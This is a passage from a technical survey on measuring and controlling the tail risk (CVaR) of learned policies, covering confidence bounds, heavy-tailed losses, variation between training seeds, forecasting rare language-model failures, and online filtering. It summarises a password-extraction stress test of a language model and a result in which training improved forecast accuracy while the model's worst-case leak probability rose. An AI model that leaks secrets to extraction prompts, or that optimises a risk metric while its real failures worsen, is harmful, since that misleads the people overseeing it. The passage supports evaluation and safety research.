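An estimate from fresh seeds still has sampling error. With the same 1% failure rate and 100 fresh seeds, the tail at α = 0.1 contains ten runs, and each failure adds 10 to the estimated CVaR. The estimate is correct on average, but it is 0 in 37% of tests, which would therefore find no risk. It is 10 in another 37%, 20 in 18%, and 30 or more in the remaining 8%.

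Tetteh and Fleming, for example, calculated worst-decile costs from 100 episodes per policy. That was enough to reveal tail costs several times over budget, but a test that small could easily miss a failure that happens once in 100 runs.

The bootstrap, a standard way to get a confidence interval, doesn't solve this. It draws runs from the test results with replacement, recalculates CVaR, and repeats this many times. If the test contains no failures, neither does any resample, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. A limit calculated from the number of failures reflects the uncertainty better. When none of 100 runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, so CVaR could be as high as 30. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes about 300 runs without a failure.

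Running both policies on the same seeds makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old policy fails on ten of 1,000 seeds and the new one fails on five of those ten and nowhere else. If the policies were equally reliable, either one would be equally likely to be the one that fails on each of the five seeds where their results differ. The chance that the old policy fails on all five is then 1 in 32. With a separate set of seeds for each policy, a gap of ten failures to five or wider would arise by luck about one time in seven.

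To get an interval for the difference in CVaR, a team can resample seeds, keeping each seed's two losses together, then calculate both CVaRs and subtract. Taking the CVaR of the per-seed loss differences would measure regret instead.

### A confidence bound and the seeds it needs

A simple bound applies to any frozen policy if the runs are independent draws from the perturbation distribution and every loss lies between known limits a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

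$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\ \le\ \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(L)+\frac{b-a}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the hat marks the estimate from n test runs. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses this bound on separate rollouts of a policy, with δ divided among the time steps that it checks.

As in TAILOR's certificate for programs, the square root is the share of runs that could have the maximum loss b without appearing in the test. The bound assumes the test recorded runs with the minimum loss a in their place.

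The bound is wide because it holds for any pattern of losses. When each run's loss is either 0 or 100, the exact binomial limit on the failure rate is much tighter. The table gives 95% upper limits on CVaR at α = 0.1 for tests in which exactly 1% of runs fail, so the CVaR estimate is 10 in every row.

| Fresh seeds | General bound | Bound from the failure count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (the maximum loss) | 47 |
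| 1,000 | 53 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 14 | 10.5 |

Under the general bound, halving either the margin or α quadruples the number of seeds needed. A margin of 5 takes about 74,000 seeds at α = 0.1 and about 295,000 at α = 0.05. Running that many is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a real robot, where counting failures is usually better.

Other bounds relax some of the assumptions. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives an upper bound that needs no lower limit on the loss. In its experiments, this bound was usually much tighter than an earlier one by Brown. Brown's bound widens more slowly as α shrinks, in proportion to 1/√α instead of 1/α, but it requires continuous losses, so it can't be used for counts of falls or collisions. The 2019 paper also stated that its upper bound didn't depend on the maximum possible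 loss. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this. The maximum does matter, because no finite sample can put an upper limit on CVaR without some assumption about losses larger than any in the test.

### Heavy tails and corrupted runs

Some losses have no natural maximum, such as repair bills or delays in a queue. Mulumudi and colleagues replace the maximum with a weaker assumption, that the average of L raised to the power 1 + r is finite for some r between 0 and 1. A smaller r allows more extreme losses. The error in the estimated CVaR then shrinks in proportion to

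$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,n^{-r/(1+r)} .$$

Halving the error takes four times as many runs at r = 1, where the variance is finite, eight times as many at r = 0.5, and 32 times as many at r = 0.25. Mulumudi and colleagues also prove that no learning method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. A designer can often avoid the problem by defining a loss with a maximum, for instance by ending every run at a time limit.

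Heavy tails also make rankings fragile. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which one policy truly has the lower CVaR, yet adding or removing a single run can change which policy looks better. The chance of drawing such a sample falls slowly as the number of runs grows. A simple check is to leave out the worst seed and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the test needs more seeds.

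A huge loss may also come from an error, such as a logging fault or a simulation that became numerically unstable. To limit the effect of such errors, Mulumudi and colleagues split the runs into blocks and cap extreme values in each block. They then compute Rockafellar and Uryasev's function on each block, take the median across blocks, and minimise that median over the threshold t. If a share ε of the data is corrupt, the estimate's error includes a term proportional to ε^(r/(1+r))/α, which more runs can't remove.

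This estimator can be dangerous in a safety test because a real but rare failure looks much like a corrupt record. Suppose 1,000 runs contain ten failures and the team splits them into 100 blocks of ten. At least 90 blocks contain no failure, so the median excludes every failure and the estimated CVaR is 0. Larger blocks reduce the danger. When the seed reproduces the run, replaying each extreme case is safer than relying on a formula to decide which losses are real.

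### A bad run or a bad policy

Testing a policy on more perturbation seeds measures that policy more precisely, but it doesn't show how often training produces a bad one. If one training run in ten goes wrong, a study with five training seeds has a 59% chance of including no bad runs, however many episodes it tests. It would need 29 training seeds to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Chan and colleagues measured both risks on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per algorithm and task and 30 rollouts of each final policy. Soft actor-critic and a similar algorithm, TD3, had the best median performance during training, but their finished policies did relatively poorly on measures of spread and tail risk. Only three of 30 rollouts fall in the worst tenth, so the tail figure for any one policy is rough, but the experiment shows that policies with good typical performance still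 need a tail test.

Chan and colleagues compare algorithms by resampling whole training runs instead of pooling episodes. Episodes from the same policy share its faults, so ten policies with 1,000 episodes each amount to ten independent trials of the training method. They test significance with a permutation test, which randomly reassigns training runs between two algorithms and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one.

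In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) applied related measures to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained 25 agents per setting and tested each for 1,000 episodes. They scored each agent by the average number of machines under the attacker's control, including those the agent recovered within the same time step.

On a 13-machine network, agents trained with a sparse reward for keeping the attacker out had an average score of 1.29, compared with 1.41 for agents trained with the simulator's default reward (lower is better). In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse-reward agents scored 3.11 and the default-reward agents 2.02, so a study that reported only the mean would have favoured the agents with the worse tail.

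A 50-machine network shows the other kind of risk. When the defender moved first, 23 of the 25 agents trained with the sparse reward never let the attacker hold a machine. The average score over all 25 was still 1.36, so the other two must have lost about 17 machines each on average. A team that tested only one of the 23 would find no tail risk, however many test episodes it ran.

What the team deploys determines which of the two risks matters more. If it trains many policies and releases only one, it can discard the bad ones, though this takes more computing time. It must then test the chosen policy on another set of fresh seeds, because picking the policy with the best result makes that result likely to overstate its performance. A system that keeps retraining itself without such a check exposes its users to both risks.

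### Failures rarer than any test set

A language model may behave badly on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 to forecast these failures from near misses. Their method gives each test input a continuous risk score, such as the probability of a harmful response. It then plots the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fits a straight line, and extends it to rarer inputs.

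Suppose one test input in 100 scores above 3 and one in 1,000 scores above 5. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2, so the line predicts that one input in a million will score above 11.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used real user prompts marked as toxic, and the risk score came from the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was below the highest score in the larger set that stood in for deployment.

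The line can fail because the tail isn't straight, or because deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In the second case, no forecaster given only common inputs can do well if those inputs carry little information about the rare ones. An extreme-value fit like the one Pérez Mendoza and Godin use in training has the same limitation.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecaster. Their training repeats three steps:

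1. Split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large mock deployment set.
2. Forecast the mock deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and measure the squared error.
3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce that error, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour.

They tested this in two main settings, both built so that the small test set would usually miss a rare, risky kind of input. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret from prompts designed to extract it. In the other, an agent crossed a grid in which a few layouts contained many traps. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks. Calibration is a simple correction to the forecast, fitted on the training tasks.

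| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Training for forecasts | about 60 | 14 |
| Training to lower risk directly | below 6 | 15 |
| Training for forecasts, with calibration | about 75 | 52 |
| Training to lower risk, with calibration | below 6 | 26 |

Before calibration was added, ordinary training for a higher return improved the forecast on the grid as much as the method did. The password game is much stronger evidence for the method.

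Accurate forecasts and a low CVaR are separate aims. Dividing every risk score by ten lowers CVaR but leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so the forecast may still be too low by the same proportion. Forecasts can also become more accurate while the worst outcomes get worse. Schwarzer and Niekum used a safeguard that passes on an adjustment to a score only if it would lower that score. When they removed it and trained on a single fixed split, the squared forecast error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard, the highest leak probability fell about as much as it did under direct risk reduction. Neither method was compared with CVaR training, so the experiments don't show whether CVaR training would give a safer tail.

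The evidence from natural prompts is thinner. In the first training runs on toxic prompts, the models' replies turned into strings of asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the improved forecasts from those runs. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal, reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

### Testing with a changed generator

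Fresh seeds test only conditions that the original generator can produce, so a further test is to change the generator and rerun the same frozen policies. For the hopper, an engineer might raise the maximum torso mass from 9 to 10 kg, make heavy torsos and slippery ground occur together, or add pushes that never occurred in training. Reporting the results for each change separately shows which changes a policy can't handle.

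A small shift in the distribution of conditions can change CVaR substantially. If losses lie between 0 and 100 and the new generator moves 1% of the probability to different conditions, CVaR at α = 0.1 can rise by up to 100 × 0.01/0.1 = 10. In the earlier example, CVaR would double from 10 to 20 if another 1% of runs failed. For unbounded losses, Mulumudi and colleagues prove that the possible change in CVaR shrinks more slowly than the shift. At r = 0.5, a shift one-eighth as large only halves the bound.

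Forecasts are sensitive to such changes too. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts from only the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types. The original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of about 59, nearly the same factor as without the mismatch. However, this training requires samples of the deployment prompts in advance.

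Some assumptions in a generator are easy to overlook, such as the fixed order in which attacker and defender usually move in cyber-defence simulators. With the sparse reward, Bates and colleagues found an average of 0.27 compromised machines when the defender always moved first and 6.91 when the order was random. They trained and tested each agent under the same order, so these figures show how much harder random order is but don't measure how an agent copes with an unexpected change. They recommend random order as the default.

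### Controlling the tail after deployment

Conditions can keep changing after the last test. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, leave the policy alone and adjust a single safety setting s as losses come in. In their main example, s is the toxicity score above which a filter blocks a language model's response. After each round with loss L, the method calculates

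$$u=t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(L-t,\,0),\qquad s\leftarrow s-\gamma\,(u-d),$$

where d is the CVaR limit and γ is a step size. A second update moves the threshold t towards the value that minimises the average of u so far, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

Suppose α = 0.15, d = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and t = 0.05. A response with a toxicity of 0.2 gives u = 1.05, so s falls by 0.0475 and the filter becomes stricter. A harmless response gives u = 0.05, so s rises by 0.0025. It therefore takes 19 harmless responses to offset one bad one.

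Chen and colleagues prove that CVaR over the first T rounds is at most d + C/√T, where C is a constant. The losses can drift or come from an adversary, but they must have known limits. The method must also be able to reach the lowest possible loss by making s strict enough. A chatbot can do this by showing no response, but a drone in mid-flight may have no equally safe option. The method needs to observe the loss after each round, which is difficult if harm is discovered much later.

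The guarantee applies to the whole record so far, not to the next response, and it takes effect slowly. With α = 0.15 and losses between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof still allow CVaR to exceed its limit of 0.1 by roughly 0.16 after 10,000 rounds.

In the experiments, control was much tighter than that. With responses from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, CVaR stayed close to 0.1 even when toxic responses became more common or arrived in bursts. A fixed filter, set from the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the limit by blocking far more than necessary. The benefit in this test was therefore less unnecessary blocking rather than fewer failures. The experiments used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters.

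A second test split a portfolio between US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. CVaR over 180-day windows stayed near its limit on average but rose modestly in crises such as 2008, because the method reacts only after losses occur. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) also adjusts a policy's behaviour as conditions change, but it controls the expected loss, so a team using it would still need to monitor the tail separately.
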